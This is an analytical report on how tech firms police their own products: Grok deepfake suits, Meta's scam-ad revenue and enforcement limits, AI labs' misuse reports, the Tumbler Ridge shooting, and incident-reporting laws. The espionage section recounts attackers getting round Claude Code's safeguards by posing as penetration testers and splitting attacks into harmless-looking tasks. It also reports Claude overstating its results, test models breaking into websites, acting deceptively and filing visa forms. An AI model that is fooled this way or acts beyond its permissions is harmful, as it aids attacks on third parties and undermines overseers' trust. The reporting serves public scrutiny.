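The French case is criminal. Musk didn't attend an interview on 20 April, and on 7 May the Paris prosecutor's office announced a judicial investigation, which puts judges in charge. The office asked the judges to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies, including xAI and X Corp, under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). At the end of August, a deputy prosecutor was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, in a book described in *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026). Musk has welcomed a report that American justice officials refused to help the French, according to Fortune (2026).

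In January, 35 attorneys general from US states and territories wrote to xAI, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office. They asked how the company would stop Grok from making these images, remove the existing ones, and let X users decide whether Grok could edit their content. X had let other users make that decision for the person in the photo.

Oregon and Virginia filed the first state lawsuits against SpaceX over Grok on 23 November, according to *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Virginia accuses SpaceX, X and xAI of misleading consumers about Grok's safeguards and is seeking up to $2,500 per violation, as reported in *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (Blair and Lewis, 2026).

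Both suits bear on the conflict of interest. The states allege that the companies kept the safeguards weak on purpose, to attract users to a product that was behind its rivals, according to Le Fil IA, which summarises a WIRED report. They also allege that tens of thousands of xAI's reports to the American clearing house for child abuse material were incomplete, and that the clearing house couldn't act on 90% of them. The states have yet to prove any of this, but if the suits go forward, they can demand internal messages and test results that would show whether managers considered stronger safeguards and, if so, why they rejected them.

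## Meta: selling AI ad tools and screening the ads

The states suing SpaceX over Grok hope to see internal messages about its safeguards. Similar evidence is already public about Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In November 2025 Reuters began publishing stories based on internal documents from Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety teams. Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham won a Pulitzer Prize for the series, which The Pulitzer Prizes has republished.

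Meta got more than $196 billion of its $201 billion revenue in 2025 from advertisers, according to the *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* that California's County of Santa Clara filed in May 2026. Meta sells advertisers space, gives them AI tools that write and illustrate ads, and decides which advertisers are frauds.

### What the scam ads earned

In late 2024 Meta's staff projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, including illegal gambling, sexual services and dubious health products. A narrower estimate covered "higher risk" scam ads, which show clear signs of fraud. Users saw about 15 billion of these a day, and they brought in about $7 billion a year, which works out to roughly $1.30 for every thousand times Meta showed one.

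Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". He said it had counted many legitimate ads and that the company later found the true share to be lower, but he wouldn't give a new figure. Meta told Platformer, a technology newsletter, only that fraud accounts for less than 10% of revenue (Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem*). Stone's objection is reasonable, since a first attempt to measure fraud will often count honest businesses, but he directed it at the 10% estimate, not the $7 billion one.

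Stone also said that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025 by early November, and that user reports of scam ads had fallen 58% in 18 months. The first figure can't be compared with 15 billion a day, because Meta can show one ad to millions of people. Platformer notes that Google removed 415 million scam ads in 2024, but a company can remove more ads because it looks harder or because it attracts more fraud. The fall in user reports is more encouraging, but it may partly reflect people giving up on reporting. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scammers' messages.

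Meta executives set a target of cutting the share of revenue from ads for scams and banned goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027. The County of Santa Clara points out that Meta could meet a target like this by increasing its other revenue. Growth in total revenue would account for much of the cut planned for 2025. The ads brought in $16.6 billion at 10.1% of 2024 revenue and would bring in $14.7 billion at 7.3% of 2025 revenue, a 12% drop in dollars compared with a 28% drop in share.

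### When Meta banned an advertiser

Reuters reported that Meta banned advertisers only if its automated systems estimated at least a 95% chance that they were committing fraud. If those estimates are accurate, a group of 100 advertisers who each scored 90% would include about 90 fraudsters and 10 honest businesses, and Meta would have let all 100 keep advertising. There is good reason for caution, because a mistaken ban can cut a small shop off from most of its customers. But Meta could also have held back the ads of anyone who scored 90% until they verified their identity.

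Meta's rules were looser for customers who spent more. It blocked a small advertiser only after eight automated flags for financial fraud, or four when employees escalated the problem, according to Reuters and the County of Santa Clara. Some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes and stay open. Large advertisers run more ads and so get more mistaken flags, which would justify some difference. Meta could have accounted for this by counting strikes as a share of each advertiser's ads, without giving big spenders a higher limit.

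Meta also defines what counts as a scam. When police in Singapore sent it 146 examples, staff found that only 23% broke the company's rules. An internal presentation described the rest, including offers of fake concert tickets, as breaking the spirit of the rules but not their wording.

In the first half of 2025, Meta didn't allow the team that vetted suspicious advertisers to take actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the manager in charge wrote. Meta took in $90 billion in those six months, so the limit was about $135 million, or about 4% of the roughly $3.5 billion that the higher-risk scam ads earn in half a year. The limit also had to cover revenue lost when the team blocked legitimate ads by mistake.

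Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Reuters' reporting gives him some support, since Meta removed four fraudulent campaigns earlier in 2025 that brought in $67 million a month. If the team had to count all of that as lost revenue, those removals alone would have used up its half-year allowance in two months. Either the limit was flexible, or Meta counted the loss as less than the full amount. Still, the manager's message shows that someone running the work treated the figure as a constraint.

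### Penalty bids

Advertisers compete for each ad space on Meta in an automated auction. Since 2024 Meta has charged higher prices to advertisers it suspects of fraud but isn't sure enough about to ban. Its staff called these charges "penalty bids".

Suppose the highest bidder for an ad slot wins but pays only the smallest amount that would still have won. If an honest advertiser bids $4 and a suspected scammer bids $7, the suspect wins and pays $4. Now suppose Meta takes $2 off the suspect's bid when it ranks the two. The suspect still wins, $5 to $4, but now pays Meta $6, which is $2 more than before, because any lower bid would have ranked below the honest advertiser's.

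If the suspect bids $5 instead, the penalty lowers that bid to $3. The honest advertiser wins and pays $3, users see an honest ad, and Meta earns $1 less than the $4 it would have earned from the suspect.

The table covers ten such auctions. The suspect bids $7 in three of them and $5 in the other seven, and a second honest advertiser bids $3 every time.

| Meta's policy | Scam ads shown | Income per scam ad | Total income |
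|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 10 | $4 | $40 |
| $2 penalty | 3 | $6 | $39 |
| Ban | 0 | – | $30 |

In this example, the penalty removes most of the scam ads and costs Meta almost nothing, because Meta earns 50% more from each one that remains. Stone described a similar result in Meta's tests, where scam reports fell and overall ad revenue fell slightly. The effect on revenue depends on how much the suspects are willing to pay. If the suspect bid $7 in four of the ten auctions, Meta's income would rise to $42.

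The last row also affects how many scam ads Meta could remove under the 0.15% limit. A ban removes $40 of scam revenue but costs Meta only $10, because honest ads fill the spaces. If Meta counted losses this way and the same ratio held, the $135 million limit would have allowed it to remove about $540 million of scam ads, or 15% of the half-year total. That is more than 4%, but most of the scam ads would still have run.

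The County of Santa Clara argues that Meta should have rejected ads it had already identified as likely scams, and that charging a penalty instead is a way of profiting from them. That goes too far for an advertiser with a 50% chance of being a fraud, because a ban would hit as many honest businesses as fraudulent ones, and a higher price is a sensible compromise. The argument is much stronger when the chance is 90%. The penalty also drives out the suspected advertisers who bid least, and those who can still afford the ads may be the ones who take the most from each victim.

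Meta also applied the charge to a customer it had found breaking its rules. In 2024 it found that more than half the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology violated its rules against deceptive practices. The company was among Meta's 200 largest advertisers worldwide, and Meta charged it more rather than dropping it. Meta told Reuters that it later cut ties. Reporters who visited the address listed for the company's headquarters found a residential street in a mountain town.

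### The China team

China's government blocks Facebook and Instagram but lets Chinese companies advertise on them to people abroad. These companies spent more than $18 billion with Meta in 2024. Meta calculated that about 19% of the money, over $3 billion, came from ads for scams, gambling, pornography and other banned content, and that about a quarter of all such ads on its platforms came from China.

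Meta set up a team to deal with the problem, and in the second half of 2024 banned ads fell from 19% to 9% of its Chinese revenue. At that year's sales, the difference is worth about $1.8 billion a year. Late in 2024, according to an internal document, the team was "asked to pause" because of an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive). Meta then disbanded the team. It also lifted a freeze on new Chinese ad agencies to "unlock" revenue, and found that half of the business from the newly approved agencies broke its rules. By the middle of 2025, banned ads were back up to about 16% of Chinese revenue.

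Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure. According to *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals 'disappointing' ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025), Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including in China, and the teams doubled their target for reducing fraud. Meta also reimposed the freeze on new agencies in late 2024 because of their misconduct.

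In February 2025 managers wrote that they would only "maintain the % of global harm" from China, which is hard to reconcile with redoubling efforts there, though a worldwide effort could well have done more good than one aimed at a single country. Stone later told Reuters that Meta had dropped its earlier goal of bringing Chinese ads up to the standard of the rest of the world so it could concentrate on the most dangerous scams. Technical difficulty can't explain the rebound, because Meta had already shown that it could halve the problem in six months.

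An exchange in May 2025 shows the conflict more directly. Staff had found 800 Chinese accounts that ran $28 million of rule-breaking ads in a month. More than three quarters of the money came through accounts with special protection, which Meta gives to its large Chinese agencies. When Meta's systems flag one of these agencies' ads, the ad keeps running until a person reviews it, which can take days or never happen. An employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, and a colleague replied that it wouldn't, because "the revenue impact is too high".

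The enforcement staff proposed closing only accounts responsible for $2.8 million a month, a tenth of the total, and first wanted to check that colleagues who worked on ad sales wouldn't object. Meta said those figures weren't final and that it removed many dozens of accounts. Lazarus reports that over 18 months Meta also removed or rejected more than 46 million ads placed through Chinese agencies.

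Rob Leathern, who worked on the integrity of Facebook's ads until 2020, suggested to Lazarus that Meta measure how often each agency's ads break the rules and drop the worst agencies. That would need no new technology, since Meta was already tracking the agencies' violations.

### Checking who the advertisers are

Most advertisers need only an account with a name and a birth date, so someone Meta bans can return under another name. Google has checked the identity of more than 90% of its advertisers. Meta estimated that doing the same would cost about $2 billion, and that it could also lose up to 4.8% of its total revenue by having to turn some advertisers away, which would be another $7.9 billion based on 2024 sales. It decided to verify all advertisers only where the law required it. Stone said that verification is "not a silver bullet" and that 70% of Meta's revenue now comes from advertisers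 it considers verified.

Taiwan's regulators told Meta to verify all advertisers or pay $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profit in Taiwan, and the company rushed to comply. Taiwan's digital ministry says its measures, which include its own AI system for scanning ads, cut investment scam ads by 96%. In Meta's own tests, verification alone reduced scam ads by up to 29%.

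Some of the benefit to Taiwan came from shifting harm to other countries. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the same ads more often elsewhere, and staff wrote that "this would go for harm as well."

Meta responded differently in Japan, which was considering a similar rule. Regulators there judged its progress by searching its Ad Library, a public database of the ads it runs. Meta staff identified the most common search terms in Japan, ran the same searches, and deleted the scams that came up, aiming to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Japan did not impose the rule. Stone points out that each deletion also took the ad off Meta's platforms, so the searches did remove real scams. But they also made the library a poor guide to the ads that staff hadn't searched for.

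### AI tools that write the ads

Meta's Advantage+ creative tools can write up to five versions of an ad's headline and text, generate pictures, and add music or animation. The system then shows people the versions they are most likely to respond to. Meta said in December 2024 that more than a million advertisers had used its generative AI tools to make more than 15 million ads in one month.

Horwitz tested the tools with an ad for a fake investment scheme, after lawyers had checked his wording. The ad asked viewers whether they wanted a return of 10% a week, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. Meta's Advantage+ software offered him ten variants. One asked, "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and promised "a steady weekly income with our proven system". Horwitz had no such system, so the software had turned his question into a false promise.

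The reporter turned the variants down because Reuters doesn't allow its reporters to make false statements, so the test can't show whether Meta's reviewers or software would have stopped those variants. His original ads began to pass review within 20 minutes and reached more than 20,000 people, over three dozen of whom contacted him. He had placed the ads through agencies that used protected Chinese accounts. In an early test without that protection, Meta's systems often shut down flagged ads immediately.

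The County of Santa Clara uses this test to support a broader allegation that Meta "actively contributes to the creation and development of scam ads" and that its tools make fraud cheaper and more effective. This matters legally because American law generally protects a platform from liability for content that other people create, but not for content it helps create.

The county's evidence that Advantage+ can be used for fraud is stronger than its evidence of how often this happens. Most of its section on AI tools describes the features in Meta's own words, and its one example of a misleading result comes from Horwitz. It also cites Meta's terms of use, which warn that the output may be "inaccurate, incomplete, misleading". Sellers of AI products commonly include such warnings, so Meta's shows that it knew about a general risk, not that it knew fraudsters were using the tools. The county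 also claims, "on information and belief", that Meta can raise the 95% threshold to hit revenue targets. That phrase means the county's lawyers believe the claim but don't yet have proof.

Meta should be able to measure how many scam ads its AI tools helped to write, since it can see which ads used the tools and which ads it later removed as scams. It also scores advertisers for fraud before each auction, so it could block those with high scores from using the tools. This would cost Meta much less than banning them, and an honest business that got a high score by mistake could still write its own ads.

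### Where the lawsuits stand

The US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025 in a complaint that relied repeatedly on Reuters' reporting and accused the company of knowingly profiting from scam ads, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta is sued by U.S. Virgin Islands over ads for scams* (2025). The Consumer Federation of America followed in April 2026 and Santa Clara County in May. On 22 October Rhode Island became the first state to bring such a case, according to Stanciuc's *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (2026).

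Rhode Island also alleges that Meta's AI tools sometimes helped scammers. One of its examples is an ad that promised to reverse Alzheimer's disease in 45 days and appeared in Meta's ad library in more than 2,000 versions. The number of versions suggests automation but doesn't establish whose software wrote them. The state wants Meta to pay penalties for each violation, refund consumers and give up its profits from the ads. It also wants the court to appoint a monitor, who could give outsiders information about Meta's enforcement that doesn't come from leaks.

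These four suits share much of their evidence, so they are not four independent confirmations of Reuters' findings. No court has yet ruled on the claims in Rhode Island's case, which is only weeks old.

Meta has done well against private plaintiffs. In June 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action alleging that Meta's AI tools enabled investment scams, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams*. He found that federal securities law barred the investors' state-law claims, so he did not decide whether the tools helped the scammers. In August a judge called Meta's arguments "very compelling" in a case brought by two financial professionals whom scammers had impersonated in ads, according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*. The governments' suits rest on consumer protection law and on what Meta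 told its users, so federal securities law may not bar them.

### Fines and the $25 billion penalty

Meta's staff expected fines of up to $1 billion over scam ads. In a November 2024 document, they wrote that the higher-risk ads earned $3.5 billion every six months, and that this almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". The document also records that Meta's leaders decided to act only in response to impending regulation, though Stone denies that this is company policy. In terms of the incentives described at the start, Meta expected to bear too little of the harm for enforcement to be profitable.

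Courts and states have since obtained far larger sums from Meta, although none of them concerns scam ads. On 21 October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay $25 billion for misleading Facebook users. A jury had found that 26 statements about privacy, hate speech and misinformation were wilfully false, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. Two months earlier Meta had agreed to pay nearly $18 billion to settle states' claims that it had designed its platforms to addict teenagers (Castro, 2026, *Rhode Island to receive at least $49.4 million in landmark Meta settlement*). New Mexico also won $942 million in a child safety case, a sum that Fortune (2026) compares with Meta's 2025 profit of about $60 billion.

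| Amount | What it was for | Time for higher-risk scam ads to earn it, at $7 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| $942 million | New Mexico's child safety case | 7 weeks |
| Up to $1 billion | Fines that Meta expected over scam ads | 7 weeks |
| Nearly $18 billion | Settlement with states over teenage addiction | 2½ years |
| $25 billion | New Mexico's case over false statements | 3½ years |

The largest figure may be reduced or overturned on appeal. The jury counted almost 44 million violations by multiplying the 26 statements by the number of people in New Mexico who might have seen them. State law allows $5,000 per violation, or $219.5 billion in all, but the judge cut the amount to about $570 per violation, according to *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026). Meta, which had argued for no more than $3.45 billion, says it will appeal. Its lawyers say the state never showed that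 anyone in New Mexico saw the statements or relied on them.

*Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) reports that legal experts consider this way of counting open to challenge. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, asked how many times the same company can dupe a single person. The jury's total implies an audience of about 1.7 million people. If an appeal court counted each person once and kept the judge's $570, the penalty would fall to about $960 million, close to the fines Meta had expected over scam ads.

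The appeal could take three or four years, but this time the delay would be expensive because interest adds 15% a year, or about $10.3 million a day.

If the method of counting stands, it could make the scam-ad suits much more dangerous for Meta. Santa Clara County and Rhode Island both accuse Meta of making false promises about safety and seek civil penalties. But a company can reduce its exposure to penalties for false statements by promising less, without removing any scams. Taiwan's fine applied to each unverified scam ad, so Meta could avoid it only by checking its advertisers or leaving the market.

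## Misuse reports that AI labs write about their own models

Outsiders learn about criminals and spies who use chatbots mainly from reports that AI companies choose to publish, whereas most of what they know about Meta's scam ads comes from leaked documents. OpenAI began issuing these reports in 2024, and Anthropic's latest runs to more than 140 pages. The reports can help other people defend themselves, but they also let a company choose which abuses of its product the public hears about.

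### From a flagged chat to a published case

Anthropic's classifiers and staff find some of the misuse it investigates. Other leads come from security industry partners and public sources, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*. Investigators also identify the people behind the accounts they ban when the evidence allows. The company decides separately whether to tell the police, and it may want much stronger evidence before it does.

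Misuse through a programming interface is harder to deal with because the account holder may be innocent. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes extortionists who stole AI access keys from a company they had broken into and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

A published case usually covers who was behind the activity, what they asked the model to do and how far they got. The cases most useful to defenders also list indicators of compromise, which are traces such as web addresses or the names of malicious programs. Other companies can search their own networks for these traces without having to trust the AI lab's account.

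### What the latest reports contain

| Report | Cases | Numbers given | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Two influence campaigns from China | None for banned accounts | Screenshots of posts on X, with hashtags |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Cases in seven areas, from hacking to biological misuse | More than 20 organisations targeted in one Russian espionage case | Names of malware, some web addresses, a matching Microsoft report |
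| OpenAI, October 2026 | One Russian and one Iranian influence campaign | Seven fake journalists and nearly 100 articles | The name of a fake research centre, but not of the publications that ran the articles |

The missing outlet names matter in the Iranian case. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that one of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. OpenAI may have had good reasons not to embarrass editors who had been fooled, but the outlets' readers can't tell from its report whether they saw the articles.

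Google can check its findings more easily because it owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for the victims. Its analysts can compare what people asked its Gemini model with what turned up on a hacked network. In November 2025 Google described PROMPTFLUX, an experimental malicious program that asked Gemini to rewrite its code so that antivirus software would miss it. Other security companies can examine a program like that without the chat logs, which only the AI company can see. But because Google sells Mandiant's services, its reports also advertise them.

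AI labs publish individual cases of misuse more often than totals. Anthropic has published an analysis of 832 accounts that it banned for breaking its rules on hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, or about 16 a week. No one outside the company can tell whether that is a lot, because a low number could mean either that abuse is rare or that the company misses most of it. Anthropic also told investors that customers who had broken its rules brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue.

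Anthropic also warns that the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. The contents page gives some idea of the effect, with 40 pages on influence operations, 37 on hacking, and four on scams and fraud. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) has eight pages on scams.

### Anthropic's espionage report

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. It was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The operators told Claude that they worked for a security company testing its clients' defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. According to Anthropic, Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and people stepped in at only four to six points in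 each campaign, for example to approve the move from scanning a network to breaking in.

The percentage of an attack's work attributed to AI is less precise than it sounds. If software carries out 900 of an attack's 1,000 actions, it has done 90% of the work by that count, even if the other 100 include every choice that mattered. Hackers have automated network scanning for decades, so a high percentage doesn't by itself show that AI made the attack possible.

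Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise. Anthropic did not name any of the 30 targets, and without them a company that feared it was one had nothing to search for. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. LeCun also had an interest in the matter, because Meta gave away open models.

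The report also worked as an advertisement, because it turned an abuse of Claude into a reason to buy it. Anthropic defended its decision to keep selling the model by arguing that the abilities that make Claude useful to attackers also make it essential to defenders, which may well be true. It added that its own investigators had used Claude to analyse the attack.

Other details make the report look less like an advertisement. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had often exaggerated its results to the attackers, such as by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. The day after publication, Anthropic also corrected its claim about the speed of the attack, from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The mistake had made Claude look far more formidable, and outsiders couldn't catch it because they didn't have the logs.

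Later support for the report has come largely from Anthropic. In September 2026 it wrote that the method had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. It also pointed to PentAGI, a free program that reproduces much of the automation and that outsiders can test. This makes the November account more plausible but does not establish what happened to the 30 targets. AI CERTs, a training company, notes that some researchers still urge caution because independent validation is limited.

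The September report was more useful to defenders because it lists the malware used by a Russian espionage group that had tampered with hotel Wi-Fi to infect guests' devices. Microsoft, working from different evidence, had described the same technique in July. Microsoft's report supports Anthropic's account of the break-ins, but the claims about how much of the work Claude did still rest on Anthropic's own logs.

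### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and a teacher at a school before killing herself, according to DW.

OpenAI had banned the B.C. mass shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June. Automated tools and human investigators had identified it while looking for people misusing the models "in furtherance of violent activities", according to CJDC-TV's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, Fortune (2026) reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. They decided against it because the activity didn't meet the company's threshold of "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI said it tries not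 to refer people too readily because a police visit can be distressing, according to Seek Your Sounds.

That concern has a solid statistical basis. Suppose a company flags 10,000 accounts for violent content and 10 of the users are planning an attack. If its reviewers refer eight of those 10 to the police, along with 2% of everyone else, the police get about 208 names, and about 200 of those people were writing fiction, venting or asking for help. Whether 200 needless visits are worth eight real warnings depends on what the police do when they arrive. The police may also be able to narrow down the list using things the company doesn't know, such as whether someone has a gun or a history of threats.

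No published evidence shows that revenue influenced the decision not to call the police. OpenAI had already lost her as a customer when it banned her, so a call would have cost it almost nothing more. The company has a commercial interest in keeping users' trust, because people who confide in a chatbot may leave if they think it reports them. But that fear is also a reason to protect their privacy. Privacy and uncertainty are enough to explain the decision, though they don't prove it was right.

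They don't explain two other failures. After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had named her, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). The day after the shooting, OpenAI's representatives attended a previously arranged meeting with provincial officials and didn't mention her, though they may not yet have known that the killer was a former user. The company asked the province for a police contact the day after the meeting.

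In late February, after a meeting in Ottawa that federal ministers called "disappointing", OpenAI announced changes to its rules. It promised to refer more cases, better detect banned users who return, and give the Canadian police a direct contact. Ann O'Leary, its vice-president for global policy, said that under the new rules the company would refer the account it banned in June 2025, according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account*. OpenAI could therefore have lowered its referral threshold earlier without new technology.

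The government responded in those weeks by pressing the company and reviewing its letter, so OpenAI had set the new threshold itself and could change it again. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called for a national rule on when AI companies must report a threat. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April, Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

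The case also exposes a gap in the threat reports. OpenAI's February 2026 report lists cases of scams, covert influence and the targeting of individuals, but none of a user who seemed to be planning violence. The company has good reason not to publish stories about identifiable people it suspects, but it could publish the number of bans on such users, and how many led to a call to the police, without identifying anyone.

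### What the companies now have to report

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. The FTC asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as privacy policies and marketing materials, according to Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News. Curi's source also said the agency planned to make top AI executives testify about their products.

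Mills (2026) revealed in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of potential incidents, some of them previously undisclosed. The investigation grew out of several incidents in which models that the companies were still testing had broken into websites or behaved deceptively. This problem differs from customer misuse, but outsiders again depended on the companies to disclose what had happened.

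Anthropic told the State Department in October that one of its test models had submitted one visa application through a public government form in May and 19 in August. The White House's AI task force responded by ordering all AI companies to report such incidents and fix their causes. According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), the task force's statement didn't specify any penalties. Anthropic's disclosure came more than four months after the May application, but the delay doesn't show concealment unless Anthropic knew about the application for much of that time.

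Other duties come from legislation.

| Law | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents", such as loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, or a catastrophe | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar incidents | 72 hours |
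| EU AI Act, since August 2025 | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models, including deaths they cause indirectly | "Without undue delay" |

None of these laws is aimed at the kind of warning OpenAI had in June 2025. California's law defines a catastrophe as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, so the Tumbler Ridge shooting would have fallen well short. The EU's definition is wider and might cover a similar shooting in Europe, but only after someone had died. The Californian reports are also confidential. The state will publish anonymised summaries, which may help show how common incidents are but won't let readers check a particular company's account.

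### Do the labs report too little or too much?

These cases give some support to the suspicion that companies hide misuse to protect sales. The public learned of OpenAI's decision about Van Rootselaar from the press, and of many testing incidents from reporters or from disclosures made under government pressure. The published cases also provide little evidence about whether a company will give up good customers. OpenAI doesn't allow access from China or Russia, and the users in its June campaigns and its Russian case in October got in through software that disguised their location, so the accounts it banned were already against its rules. A report on a large American business that used ChatGPT to deceive its customers would be much stronger evidence of independence.

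Some critics suspect the opposite, that companies exaggerate threats. Walker (2026) reports in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has accused AI companies of trying to panic Americans into supporting rules that would form a "moat" against smaller competitors. His agency is also investigating whether the same companies' products are unsafe. The two positions are compatible, because a company can exaggerate distant dangers while playing down the ones its customers face now.

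OpenAI's June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), is the best test of this suspicion. It described Chinese accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI needs more data centres, and local opposition blocked or delayed projects worth more than $150 billion in 2025. The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026) called the timing "convenient". It also quoted Darren Linvill of Clemson University, whose team had looked for coordinated Chinese efforts of this kind and hadn't "found much".

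A company can benefit politically from an accurate report if it chooses the right subject. OpenAI didn't exaggerate the campaign's success. It put the activity in the lowest category of a scale for influence operations, and its lead investigator, Ben Nimmo, stressed that the debate over data centres predated the campaign. Some politicians were less careful. Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate Chinese influence on opposition to data centres, according to *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers*.

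OpenAI's choice of subject looks more self-interested elsewhere in the same report, where it included a group of fake accounts on X that claimed hackers had stolen ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI linked the accounts to one of the Chinese campaigns and called their claims "entirely false", but it found no sign that they had posted text from its models. The posts attacked the company's reputation and were not a misuse of its product.

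Both companies also report on rivals who copy their models by training new ones on the models' answers, a practice called distillation. In its September report, Anthropic accuses the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek of this, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). A copy may lack the original's safeguards, which can create security risks, but the most obvious victim is the company writing the report. Anthropic also says it found no misuse of its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one distillation case. Good safeguards may explain this, but the claim would also reassure buyers, and outsiders cannot test it from the report.

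OpenAI's October report played down the role of AI, concluding that the Russian and Iranian operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". OpenAI would probably not have written that if it mainly wanted to advertise its model's power.

The evidence therefore fits selective reporting better than either hiding or exaggerating all misuse. Reports about foreign spies are impressive and cost a company few legitimate sales, while reports of ordinary fraud by paying customers are embarrassing and dull. Companies could also choose the same cases for innocent reasons. Reports on state-backed operations are more useful to other investigators, and a company that wrongly accuses a business in its own country risks a libel suit.

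Outside investigators could distinguish between these explanations by comparing a lab's records with attacks that others have found. Suppose security companies, working from victims' computers, find 50 attacks in which criminals used the lab's model. If the lab's records show that it had already detected 40 of them, it catches about 80% of such attacks. If it had disclosed only five of those 40, its main problem is failing to disclose attacks rather than failing to detect them. The investigators could then check whether the 35 undisclosed cases came from larger customers than the five disclosed ones, which would suggest that sales were the reason.

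The same victims' records would help test for exaggeration, because they show what the attackers did and how quickly. A lab that says its model carried out 90% of an attack should be able to match its logs to those records. For other kinds of misuse, a company could publish how many accounts it flagged, banned and referred to the police, broken down by type of harm and size of customer, and when it discovered and disclosed each serious case. The FTC has asked for both incident records and marketing materials, so its staff can at least compare what the companies knew about their models with what they told buyers.

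## Online advertising: companies that measured and policed their own market

Advertisers had to rely on ad sellers' own figures long before the public had to rely on AI companies' reports of misuse. The industry has tried outside audits and paying separate companies to look for fraud. The US government has asked a court to break up Google's advertising business.

### How an online ad is sold

When a reader opens an article on a news site, the publisher's ad server (the software that manages its ad spaces) offers a space on the page to one or more exchanges. Each exchange requests bids from advertisers' buying tools, which bid according to the budget and audience each advertiser has chosen. The ad server selects a winning bid and the page loads the ad, all within a fraction of a second. Software then counts the ad and may record whether it was visible and for how long. Advertisers use these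 figures to work out what they owe and whether the ad was worth buying.

On the open web, a different company can handle each step. On Facebook, one company handles them all, including the counting.

### Facebook's viewing times

In September 2016 the Wall Street Journal reported that for two years Facebook had overstated the average time people spent watching video ads, probably by 60% to 80%. Facebook had divided the total viewing time by the number of people who watched for at least three seconds, when it should have divided by the number who started the video. If 100 people start a video and watch for a total of 300 seconds, the average is three seconds. If only 60 of them watch for at least three seconds, Facebook's method gives an average of five seconds, which is 67% too high.

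The error grows with the share of people who scroll past, so it was largest for unpopular ads. An overstatement of 60% to 80% means that about 56% to 63% of viewers watched for at least three seconds. Advertisers who sued Facebook alleged an overstatement of 150% to 900%, which would mean that only 10% to 40% did. Both ranges could be right for different videos.

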